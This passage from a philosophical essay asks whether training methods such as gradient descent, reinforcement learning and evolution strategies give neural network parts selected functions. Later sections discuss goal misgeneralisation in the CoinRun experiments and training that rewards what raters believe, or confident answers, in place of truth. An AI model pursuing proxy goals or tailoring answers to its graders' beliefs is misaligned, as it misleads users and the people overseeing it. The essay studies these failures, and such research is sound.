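Here w stands for all the weights, and L, the loss, is a number that measures how badly the network predicts. The gradient, ∇L(w), gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

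The new weights are a copy, in Millikan's sense, of the old ones, with small changes. But there is only one network at a time. The program calculates the effects of small changes without building the altered networks and keeping the best. In its basic form, gradient descent also keeps the new weights even if they are worse. The sequence of networks is therefore a lineage without competitors, like the successive states of the Earth's orbit, except that the changes depend on how well the network predicts.

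Rivalry may still occur inside the network. In an invented example, two circuits contribute to one output, which should equal 1. Each circuit is a chain of two equal weights, w₁ in the first and w₂ in the second. The first circuit contributes 2w₁² and the second w₂², so the remaining error is e = 1 − 2w₁² − w₂². If the loss is half the square of this error, each step makes these changes:

change in w₁ = 2ηe × w₁

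change in w₂ = ηe × w₂

Each weight grows in proportion to its size, as a breeding population does, and growth stops when no error remains. If both weights start at 0.1 and the steps are small, the first circuit ends up supplying about 93 per cent of the output and the second about 7 per cent. Without the first circuit, the second would have supplied all of the output.

Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. The remaining error then settles at a level that is just enough to sustain the first circuit but too low to sustain the second, which fades. Both circuits depend on the remaining error, which is limited, and the first lasts by leaving too little for the second. This fits Garson's amended definition, although he offers it as a theory of biological functions.

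An engineer could test whether circuits in real models compete like this by disabling one circuit early in training and seeing whether another grows in its place. The kitten experiments similarly showed what happened when one eye had no competition. If an induction head had no rival, training only strengthened it, and Garson holds that this kind of construction creates no new function.

### A step of reinforcement learning

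In reinforcement learning, the model does try things. The simplest method, the policy gradient, uses this update:

new θ = θ + α(r − b)∇log π(a)

The model's adjustable numbers are θ, and π(a) is the probability the model gave to a, the action it took. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable, and α is the learning rate. The update makes an action more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

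Suppose there are two actions, A and B, each with its own adjustable number, and the probability of A is

π(A) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The model happens to take action A and earns a reward of 1, against a baseline of 0.5, with a learning rate of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for θA and −0.5 for θB, so:

new θA = 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25

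new θB = 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = −0.25

The probability of A is now 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. If the model takes A again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.71. B becomes less probable each time, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Some models of the brain similarly keep the total strength of a cell's synapses constant, so that strengthening one weakens the others.

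If the model had instead taken B and earned nothing, θB would again have fallen to −0.25 and θA risen to 0.25. A would have reached the same probability of 0.62 without the model ever having taken it. A would have had no effects yet that could explain its rise, so it would have no selected function on either theory. Likewise, in Garson's octopus example, the retreat synapse gains its advantage when an attack goes badly, before it has caused any retreat. It can acquire the function of causing retreat only if later retreats help to keep it in place.

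An action can also become more probable by luck, much as a gene variant can spread by chance. If A and B both always earn 1 and the baseline stays at 0.5, the probability of whichever action the model takes first rises to 0.62. Engineers can avoid this by sampling several answers to the same question and using their average reward as the baseline. If every answer earns 1, the probabilities don't change. If two answers earn 1 and two earn 0, the average is 0.5, so the successful answers become more probable and the others less probable.

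### The action, the disposition or the circuit

The sampled action is over before the update takes place, but the program computes the update from a record of it. If the model had taken a different action and earned the same reward, the update would have made that action more probable instead. The rewarded action is therefore part of the reason that later actions of the same kind resemble it, which is what Millikan means by copying. The case for copying is even more direct than with the pigeon, because the record of the earlier action enters the calculation.

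A philosopher who doubts that actions reproduce can say that training selects the model's *disposition* to take A in that situation. This disposition and a disposition to take B both persist from one occasion to the next. They compete for each occasion, since the model can take only one of the two actions. Garson suggests that this is the best description of trial-and-error learning in animals.

Evidence that training favoured an answer does not show that each circuit involved in producing it has a selected function. The update changes all the weights that affected the probability of the answer, including some that had nothing to do with its success, and these weights need not have competed with each other. Garson similarly argues that, in drug addiction, taking the drug acquires a function because the brain's reward system reinforces it over other behaviour, even if the synapses responsible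 grew stronger only through use. A separate question is whether the function of giving the answer is to earn reward or to do what the grader meant to encourage.

### Populations of networks

Engineers can also train a network with an evolution strategy, which is much closer to natural selection. A program makes many copies of the network, changes each one slightly at random, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights towards those of the better copies and starts again.

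For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and its score is −(w − 3)², which is highest when w is 3. The weight is now 1. The program tries 0.9 and 1.1, which score −4.41 and −3.61. The score rises by 0.8 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. Following the gradient of the score gives the same result, because the slope of −(w − 3)² at 1 is also 4.

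In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved a related result for networks in general. They considered training by random mutation, in which the score determines whether each mutation survives. When the mutations are very small, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and the noise cancels out when averaged over many runs. In their simulations, the correspondence also held for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

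The result is awkward for anyone who thinks that mutation gives a network functions and gradient descent does not. Two networks could have nearly the same weights at every stage of training, even though only one had rivals that lost. A selected effects theorist can accept that only that network has functions, because the theory makes functions depend on history and the two histories differ. Anyone who finds this distinction arbitrary could revise the theory so that a calculated comparison with slightly different weights counts as much as an actual rival. But this would be a new theory of function, and its defenders would need to say which calculated comparisons count.

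Evolution strategies don't fit the traditional theory perfectly either. In the example, the new weight of 1.4 depends on both 0.9 and 1.1 and is not a copy of either. A child also depends on two parents, but a real evolution strategy may blend hundreds of variants. Genetic algorithms, which copy the best networks whole and mutate the copies, are a clearer case of selection.

### Developers' choice among models

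A company usually saves many checkpoints and may train several versions of a model before releasing one. If it releases the checkpoint that writes the best software, it has chosen among real rivals based on an effect, the quality of the software they write. The candidates also compete for a single place as the released model, which could be the common resource in Garson's definition.

Picking one checkpoint out of ten is what Kingsbury calls sorting rather than selection, like finding the hardest rock on the beach. This choice explains why the company kept the model, but hardly explains how the model became able to write software. If one checkpoint in a million could write software by chance, choosing among ten would almost never find it. But companies also run many copies of the chosen model and often train its successor from the same weights. Over several rounds, the models vary, produce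 descendants and succeed to different degrees, as the traditional theory requires.

Because the company chooses deliberately, the model also has a deployment function, which depends on what people want it to do. The two functions can differ. For example, a manager who wants a model to help customers may choose a checkpoint for its high score on a software test, when it scored well only because the answers had leaked into its training data. The model's deployment function is to help customers, but the company kept it because it did well on the test.

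### Copied, merged and distilled models

An exact copy of a model's weights is as clear a case of reproduction as a photocopy. If a circuit in the original has a selected function, so does the corresponding circuit in the copy, even if the copy's owner uses it for something else. Further training may alter or damage the copied circuit, but it is still descended from the original.

Engineers sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. Every weight in the result depends on both parents, but the parents' circuits may not survive. Suppose one model copies names using a unit whose input and output weights are both 1, which contributes 1 × 1 = 1, and the other model uses a different unit in the same way. In the merged model, each unit has weights of 0.5 and contributes 0.25, so together they contribute only 0.5. The merged model could be said to have inherited two defective copying circuits.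 Even if its circuits inherit their functions, the merged model as a whole needs a function of its own. Kingsbury imagines a can-opener formed by accident from parts of other devices. Its blade is for cutting and its handle is for turning, but the can-opener itself isn't for anything. There is a better case that a merged model has a function if engineers made it for a purpose, or kept it because it did better than other merges.

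Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an older one, the teacher. If the teacher had answered differently, the student would have too, so the student's answers are copies in Millikan's sense. The student's circuits are not necessarily copies, because they may produce the same answers in a different way. The student's habits of answering can therefore inherit functions from the teacher even if its circuits inherit none.

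On Millikan's theory, a trained network could also have functions without ever having had rivals. It could derive them from the method that produced it, as a chameleon's new skin pattern derives its function from the colour-changing mechanism. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every selected effects theory needs such derived functions, because they follow from the fact that some mechanisms have the function of making things that fit their circumstances.

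Training methods may work in the same way. Engineers have repeatedly chosen gradient descent over other methods because it produces networks that fit their data. On Millikan's theory, the method plausibly has the function of producing networks that do well on whatever data and objective the engineers supply. Each network would derive from the method the function of doing well on its own data. Garson finds derived functions needlessly complicated, and objects that it can be hard to tell which mechanism a function comes from. For example, the brain area that recognises written words might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, for communicating or for tracking regularities. This problem is smaller for AI models, because engineers often record which methods they tried and why they preferred one.

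### A verdict on each kind of training

| Kind of training | Traditional theory | Generalized theory |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on fixed data | Not selection, though the network may derive a function from the training method | Not selection of the network, but possibly selection among circuits that compete to reduce the same error |
| Reinforcement learning | Selection of actions, if later actions count as copies of rewarded ones | Selection of dispositions that compete for occasions to act |
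| Evolution strategies | Selection, most clearly when the program copies the best networks whole | Selection, because the variants compete to shape the next round |
| Developers' choice among models | Sorting if it happens once, and selection if the chosen models have descendants over several rounds | Selection, if the candidates compete for one release |

A large language model usually goes through more than one of these processes, so its parts can acquire functions at different times. Suppose an induction head formed in pre-training with no rival circuit. If later training damaged the head in some checkpoints, and the company repeatedly rejected those checkpoints because they garbled names, copying would have helped the head persist. On the generalized theory, the head would then have the selected function of copying, even though selection did not produce it.

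## Which functions training gives a model

If training is the kind of selection that gives things functions, we still need to work out which functions it gives. For example, a chatbot may answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. During pre-training, the weights behind this answer helped the model predict the next words of documents. During later training, they helped it give answers that were true, that human raters liked and that earned reward. The function of these weights could therefore be to predict text, to track facts about the world or to please raters.

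Hearts have a similar series of effects. A heart contracts, which moves blood, which keeps the animal alive, which lets it breed. Every trait that selection favours helps animals leave descendants, so if we called this the heart's function, we wouldn't distinguish it from the kidney's. Similarly, every part of a model that reinforcement learning favoured helped to earn reward, so a useful description of a part's function has to include how that part helped.

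### Tracking the world by predicting text

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that training gives some parts of language models functions that involve the world. It starts from a puzzle described by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, but every definition leads to more unfamiliar words and never to the things they name. A language model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position. When it writes the word "Poland", perhaps nothing inside it is about the country, and people merely read that meaning into its output.

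Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models easily meet the first condition, because the models learn from what people write, and people's dealings with the world shape their writing. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it.

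For the condition about selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between proximate and ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is the task it is directly trained to do, such as predicting the next token. An ultimate function is a further role that training selects for, which may depend on things outside the text.

They argue mainly from the training that follows pre-training. If raters prefer accurate answers, the internal states that help the model give such answers persist because they carry information about the facts. Those states then have the function of tracking the facts, even if the model makes many mistakes, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. Rewards for helpfulness can have a similar effect, since instructions for mending a tap are helpful only if they work on a real tap.

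They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can produce such functions, because people express the same fact in many ways. In an invented example, a collection of documents states the capital of each of 200 countries in the same 500 wordings. A model could memorise all 100,000 sentences, or it could store the 200 pairs of countries and capitals and the 500 wordings, only 700 items in total. A model has a limited number of weights, so training tends to favour the compact solution, in which part of the model keeps track of what the sentences are about.

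The clearest evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the researchers trained probes, which are separate programs, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered this activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model's predictions changed to match the new position. The model did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

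Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these internal states have the function of carrying information about the board. They accept that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because its rules strictly determine which moves are legal. Ordinary text has few such rules, so pre-training on it may produce functions of this kind only in limited areas.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. They don't think it matters that training changes weights in the direction of lower loss, whereas mutations are random. They add that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. For example, a model that represents some physics will be better at predicting a physics textbook.

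This makes it easy for weights to have a function, but the function may have nothing to do with physics. Weights could reduce the loss on physics textbooks by representing forces and masses, or by recording which words tend to follow "force" and "mass".

### Facts or word statistics

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that pre-training gives a model any function involving the world. He imagines a model that learns from a sophisticated artificial language whose words don't refer to anything. The model would presumably still become good at predicting the next word, so prediction doesn't require tracking anything outside the text.

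The example shows that training on prediction doesn't *guarantee* that a model will have the function of tracking facts. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such functions sometimes arise. Also, unlike the imaginary language, English has many patterns that result from facts about the world, and a model could use those facts to predict the patterns.

Grindrod thinks that a model's words can have functions even if its internal states do not. On Millikan's theory of language, people keep reproducing words and sentence forms because these do something useful for both speakers and hearers. The function of statements, for instance, is to give hearers true beliefs. Grindrod argues that pre-training makes a model sensitive to the reasons people have had for using each word, so its sentences belong to the same lineage as theirs. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would then have its usual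 function when a chatbot writes it, but we can't infer from this the function of the weights that produced the sentence.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, offers a way to investigate the weights. Researchers often find that a model's internal activity has the same structure as something in the world. For example, words for similar colours produce similar patterns of activity. Williams warns that such matches are easy to find and may mean nothing. Activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance. A match matters only if the system uses it and the system's success depends on how close the match is.

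To apply this test, researchers need to know what counts as success. Shea counts an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past, and Williams applies this idea to training. Pre-training stabilises probable continuations of a text and doesn't penalise the most probable one for being false. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, however, can stabilise true answers *because* they are true.

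He illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it. A model that has only had pre-training keeps answering "Warsaw". That answer still succeeds if the model's task is to produce the most probable next word, because most people still write "Warsaw", but it now fails if the task is to name the capital.

A model whose only task is prediction might still track real capitals because doing so helps it predict. To imitate somebody who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the true capital and then change it. Alternatively, it might rely entirely on which city names appear near which country names. Williams suggests an experiment to distinguish these hypotheses, which works because the city named most often with a country is sometimes not its capital. "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra",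 and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja".

In an invented version of the experiment, a pre-trained model gives the actual next token an average probability of 0.40. A researcher adjusts its internal activity to match the real capitals more closely, and the average rises to 0.46. An equally large adjustment towards the word statistics raises it only to 0.42. This difference would be evidence that the model's success at prediction depends more on its match with the real capitals than on its match with the word statistics.

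Williams discusses a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes close to this. They pushed two models' internal activity away from the pattern for a city's true latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the country the city was in. But they did not try a similar change to the word statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true. Williams thinks they should have measured how probable the answers were as text, because neither model had received human feedback.

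The models may also be using something other than real capitals or word statistics. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's internal states might track features of the world that don't match any human concept. If so, a researcher who tested only these two familiar hypotheses would choose the one that fit the evidence better, even though both were wrong.

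### Truth and approval

Grindrod objects to the argument from later training on the grounds that this stage is too minor. Models could already produce impressive text after pre-training, so he finds it odd that a little extra training should determine whether their internal states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having a function are separate matters. Many simple animals have internal states that represent the world, and a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of success without adding much ability. This is a good reply, because under the selected effects theory a trait's function depends on why the trait persisted, not on how remarkable it is.

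A more serious difficulty is that raters reward answers they *believe* to be true. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false, and misjudge 50 of them. A model that always gave the true answer would win 950 comparisons, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would win all 1,000, so selection would slightly favour matching the raters' beliefs. If the raters made no mistakes, both models would win every comparison, and we could not tell from the scores which property selection favoured, as with the frog whose prey was always both a fly and a small dark moving thing.

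Companies often use the raters' preferences to train a second network, called a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers in place of the raters. If the reward model has learned to score confident answers higher, training can favour confidence even where it misleads people and the raters would have noticed. An auditor could look for cases in which the truth, the raters' opinions and the reward model's scores differ, and see which of the three the chatbot's answers follow.

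Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the whole comparison with animals. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so selection on frogs depended directly on catching flies. A language model succeeds by producing adequate language, and Cojocariu argues that its connection with the world is borrowed from the raters, who have seen and handled the things they read about, so selecting for adequate language does not select for contact with the world. He concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish a model with a real connection to the world from one that is only good with words.

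Training can still select for truth when raters judge the answers. A fruit grower who tastes her apples and takes cuttings from the sweetest tree is selecting for sweetness, even though the tree's success depends on her judgement. This works only as long as she can taste the sugar. Similarly, raters who look up each answer select for accuracy, while raters who go by what sounds right may select for plausibility. Cojocariu's objection is therefore much stronger against some kinds of training than others, and a company's instructions to its raters would be evidence of how strongly it applies.

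Cojocariu has a further reason for his view, which better evidence about raters would not address. He thinks a real connection with the world comes from an organism's own encounters with it, as when a cat stalks a mouse. A child has such a connection with cats before she learns the word "cat". Somebody could accept this and still hold that training gave part of a model the function of carrying information about capitals. Cojocariu would deny only that this function is enough to connect the model with the world.

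Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that connecting a language model to a robot does not by itself avoid the problem. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke instructions down into steps and a separate controller carried them out. The engineers did not adjust the language model according to whether the robot succeeded, so working with the robot gave it no new functions. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast systems like SayCan with newer ones such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of movements together. They think training selects some of these newer models' internal states because those states help the robot bring about particular changes in the world.

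Which functions training gives a model depends on what engineers score and which recordings they use. Suppose they score only how closely the model copies the recorded movements of a human operator. If the operator drops a cup in one recording, training on that recording makes the model more likely to drop the cup. Training favours getting the cup safely onto the table only if the engineers score the result or leave out the failed attempts.

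### Functions from intentions and present use

A chatbot is also an artefact, and people usually explain what an artefact is for by the intentions of its makers or users. This works for the chatbot as a whole but is harder for its parts. Engineers know what a brake pad is supposed to do, but training produces the parts of a neural network without anyone planning them. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that these parts have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

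A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, disagrees. Etiological functions are functions that come from a thing's history, and AI metasemantics concerns what gives AI systems' internal states their meaning. On the paper's account, a system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A part gets its own deployment function from what it contributes to the function of the whole, even if nobody knows that the part exists.

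The paper's example is the concrete that the ancient Romans used in seawater, which is unusually durable because some of its minerals form tiny plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted the concrete to last in the sea. The paper concludes that forming the structures was a function of the minerals. Similarly, a part of a chatbot could have the function of supplying the names of capital cities because people use the chatbot to answer factual questions.

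Deployment functions resemble Cummins's causal role functions, since both depend on what a part contributes to the whole. But deployment functions also depend on people's intentions, which make some outcomes count as failures. If the part of a chatbot that supplies the names of capital cities stops doing so, it has malfunctioned, because people intend the chatbot to answer correctly.

However, the definition does not easily account for broken parts. Under it, a part has a function only if it contributes to what the whole is for, and a broken part contributes nothing. The paper's phrase "characteristic contribution" presumably means what the part, or others like it, did when they worked. On that reading, the definition depends partly on history, as Garson argues every account of malfunction must, although it is a history of use rather than selection.

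People can also have conflicting intentions. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam letters, writing them becomes one of its deployment functions, and the chatbot fails at that function whenever it refuses. A defender of this account could say that functions are relative to particular people, so the refusal is a failure for the fraudster and a success for the company.

In 2017, the philosophers Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed another account that doesn't depend on past selection, which Williams mentions as an alternative to Shea's. On their goal-contribution account, a function is a stable contribution that a trait or artefact makes to the goals of organisms. These goals include survival and other things people pursue. A chatbot isn't an organism, so on this account its parts get their functions by helping the people who use it.

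The goal-contribution account and the deployment account can give different results for a product that doesn't work. If a company releases a chatbot to diagnose rare diseases and its diagnoses are no better than guesses, diagnosis is still its deployment function. On the goal-contribution account, the chatbot doesn't have that function, because it makes no stable contribution to anyone's goal of getting a diagnosis.

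### One component on each theory

An experiment by Merullo and colleagues, which Williams describes, suggests a case for comparing these theories. They found a step in some language models that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity. They then added the same pattern while the models were processing other countries. Sometimes this turned "China" into "Beijing", but often it only moved the capital up the model's ranking of possible answers. In 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

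Suppose that a component of this kind formed during pre-training because it improved the prediction of the next token. A company then releases the model, without further training, as a chatbot for answering factual questions. The theories describe the component's function as follows:

| Theory | Function of the component | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selected effects theory | Making the right next token more probable, perhaps by carrying information about real capitals | Checkpoints and training records, and experiments that separate real capitals from word statistics |
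| Intentions of engineers (Hurshman) | None that comes from intentions, if the engineers don't know how it works | What the engineers believed and planned |
| Deployment functions | Supplying the correct capital when somebody asks for it | What the company and its users want, and whether answers get worse without the component |
| Goal-contribution account | Helping users find out what they want to know | Whether the component regularly does this now |
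| Causal role functions | Whatever it contributes to the capacity that a researcher chooses to explain | The effect of switching it off on that capacity |

If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and the chatbot kept answering "Warsaw", the theories would differ on whether the component had failed. It would have failed on the deployment account, and also if training had selected it to carry information about real capitals. But if training had selected it only for predicting what people write, it would still be working properly for as long as most people wrote "Warsaw".

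The two sides can agree about what happened and still reach these verdicts. A supporter of deployment functions can accept that the component spread through the model's predictions because it lowered the loss. A selected effects theorist can accept that the company wants true answers and that users would get fewer of them without the component. If they ran Williams's experiment together and recorded its effect on both the probability and the truth of the model's answers, they would agree on both results but disagree about which one measures the component's success.

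The disagreement is especially clear in a case Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, in which two models have exactly the same weights. One went through pre-training and then learned from human feedback. The other went through pre-training only and ended up with the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. On their theory, some internal states of the first model have functions that the corresponding states of the second lack. The training records would reveal this difference, but no experiment on the finished models could. If a company used both models to answer the same questions, the corresponding parts of the two models would have the same deployment functions.

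Within the selected effects theory, there is a factual dispute about whether the component improved prediction by tracking real capitals or by tracking word statistics. Evidence could settle this even if nobody agreed on what to call a function. Further training could also bring the theories closer together. If the company rewarded true answers and this kept the component from fading, supplying true capitals would become a selected function as well as a deployment function.

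*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that researchers should describe each part of a model by its deployment function, meaning what it contributes to present uses, because they study the insides of models mainly to predict failures and make models more useful. This is a reasonable way to decide which errors matter, but explaining why the errors occur may require the training history. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by McCoy and colleagues (2024), who found that the statistics of the training text strongly shape what language models do. If a chatbot answers correctly when the right answer is a common phrase but makes mistakes when it is an unusual one, its training to predict text explains the pattern better than its present job does.

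## Why training history does not settle a system's goals

A system's goals depend on what its present dispositions steer towards, and training can preserve a disposition because of an effect that it doesn't steer towards. So even if an auditor establishes that training kept some part of a model because it had a certain effect, this doesn't show that the model has the goal of producing that effect.

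Human motives are the standard example. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' appetites and affections because they led to surviving children, yet few people try to have as many children as they can, and many use contraception. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests why selection tends to produce substitute goals, or "proxies", such as food and love. A proxy can be easier to learn than the original objective and can come up more often. An animal can find food every day, but it may have offspring only a few times in its life, which is too seldom to guide most of its decisions.

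The human case shows that selection for an effect can produce something that doesn't aim at that effect, but it doesn't show how often this happens in AI systems. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on AI motivation, points out that people are born with very few target states (suckling is one) and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. Learning within one lifetime may therefore be a closer parallel to training than evolution is. But this kind of learning can also produce goals that differ from what the feedback rewarded. A child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to want praise, or to love music and go on playing when nobody is listening.

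### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a system acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated many different levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising a few routes, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

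The researchers then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This was a small network playing a video game, so the result is weak evidence about how often today's large models acquire unintended goals. But the training history was unusually clear. The reward depended only on the coin, so if the researchers had removed it, running right would have earned nothing. The counterfactual method identifies a selected function by considering what would have happened if the two properties had not occurred together. By that method, the function of the agent's running is to get the coin. Anyone who took this function to be the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted its behavior on the new levels.

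The agent might have learned to get the coin, to go right, or to go to the end wall, which always stood beside the coin. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The system also had a second component, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same training history had thus given two components of the system different substitutes for the coin. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location, but that description fits the critic better than the agent's movements.

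Two other experiments in the study produced different kinds of error. In one, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the way the network learned.

In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and every chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to earn the most reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

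More varied training often helped. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin much less often in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But more variety was needed in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

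### How much each level tells us

Let C be the hypothesis that the agent's goal is to get the coin, and R the hypothesis that its goal is to go right. On a training level, both hypotheses predict that the agent will run to the right-hand end and touch the coin there. If each gives this result a probability of 0.98, the likelihood ratio for one level is 0.98/0.98 = 1. For a thousand such levels it is

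likelihood ratio = 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1

so a thousand successes leave the two hypotheses exactly where they started.

Now suppose a researcher puts the coin on a ledge to the left of the starting point. To use invented figures, an agent that wants the coin (C) would fetch it with probability 0.95, and an agent that only goes right (R) would stumble on it with probability 0.05. If the agent fetches the coin, the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of C. If it leaves the coin behind, the ratio is 19 in favour of R. Either result is more informative than the thousand levels before it.

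Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. An agent can do nearly this well without seeking the coin. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels because it was often in the program's path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and traps. They also saw the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

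If an agent that only goes right has a 0.555 probability of getting a randomly placed coin, a success favours C over R by a ratio of only 0.95/0.555, or about 1.7. It would take six successes in a row for the ratio to exceed 19. A single failure is stronger evidence, because it favours R by 0.445/0.05, or 8.9.

Armstrong and colleagues also showed that very little extra information can be enough to choose between the goals. Their program compared the training levels with new levels that carried no reward information, and produced two candidate objectives, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The original rewards fitted both objectives, so they could not be used to choose between them, but a person could do so by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen objective, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

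### Training that is ambiguous between objectives

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of this kind of ambiguity. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for an objective if no other policy scores higher on average. Let U be the objective used in training, V another objective, and S the set of conditions under which training takes place. The training environment is ambiguous between U and V when

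optimal policies for U under s = optimal policies for V under s, for every s in S

In the coin experiment, U scores the agent for getting the coin, V scores it for reaching the right-hand end, and the coin is at that end in every condition in S. Adding conditions in which the coin is elsewhere removes the ambiguity.

Friedl and colleagues then consider training methods that might produce any agent that performs optimally under the training conditions. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between U and V, and agents that pursue V do very badly on U under some other conditions, such a method may produce an agent that pursues V under those conditions.

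The theorem shows only that perfect performance in training cannot, by itself, guarantee that a system has the intended goal. It does not establish how probable an unintended goal is. Real training methods favour some successful agents over others, as the maze agent's preference for colour over shape shows, and a method might happen to favour the intended goal. Removing the ambiguity does not guarantee the intended goal either, because real training often stops short of the best possible policy.

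One of the paper's examples resembles the problem with human raters, who reward the answers they believe to be true. An engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, and makes no mistakes during training. The model might still learn to predict what the engineer would conclude rather than whether the code is correct. The two differ only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer does make mistakes and the model can learn their pattern, every optimal agent will predict the engineer's conclusions.

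### Limits on predicting an agent from its behaviour

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices, because these also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an agent's past behaviour can narrow the range of choices it might make. They assume that the agent chooses the action that is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

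In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects recovery. In training, 40 per cent of patients have the first level. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the first level.

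The training data show what happens to the 40 per cent who had that level anyway. They don't show what would happen to the other 60 per cent if a drug changed their blood pressure. With treatment 1, the system could expect anything from 40 per cent of all patients to recover, if none of the others did, to 100 per cent, if all of them did. With treatment 0, it could expect between 20 and 80 per cent. The difference in expected recovery, treatment 1 minus treatment 0, therefore lies between

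0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The system might prefer either treatment, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour in training.

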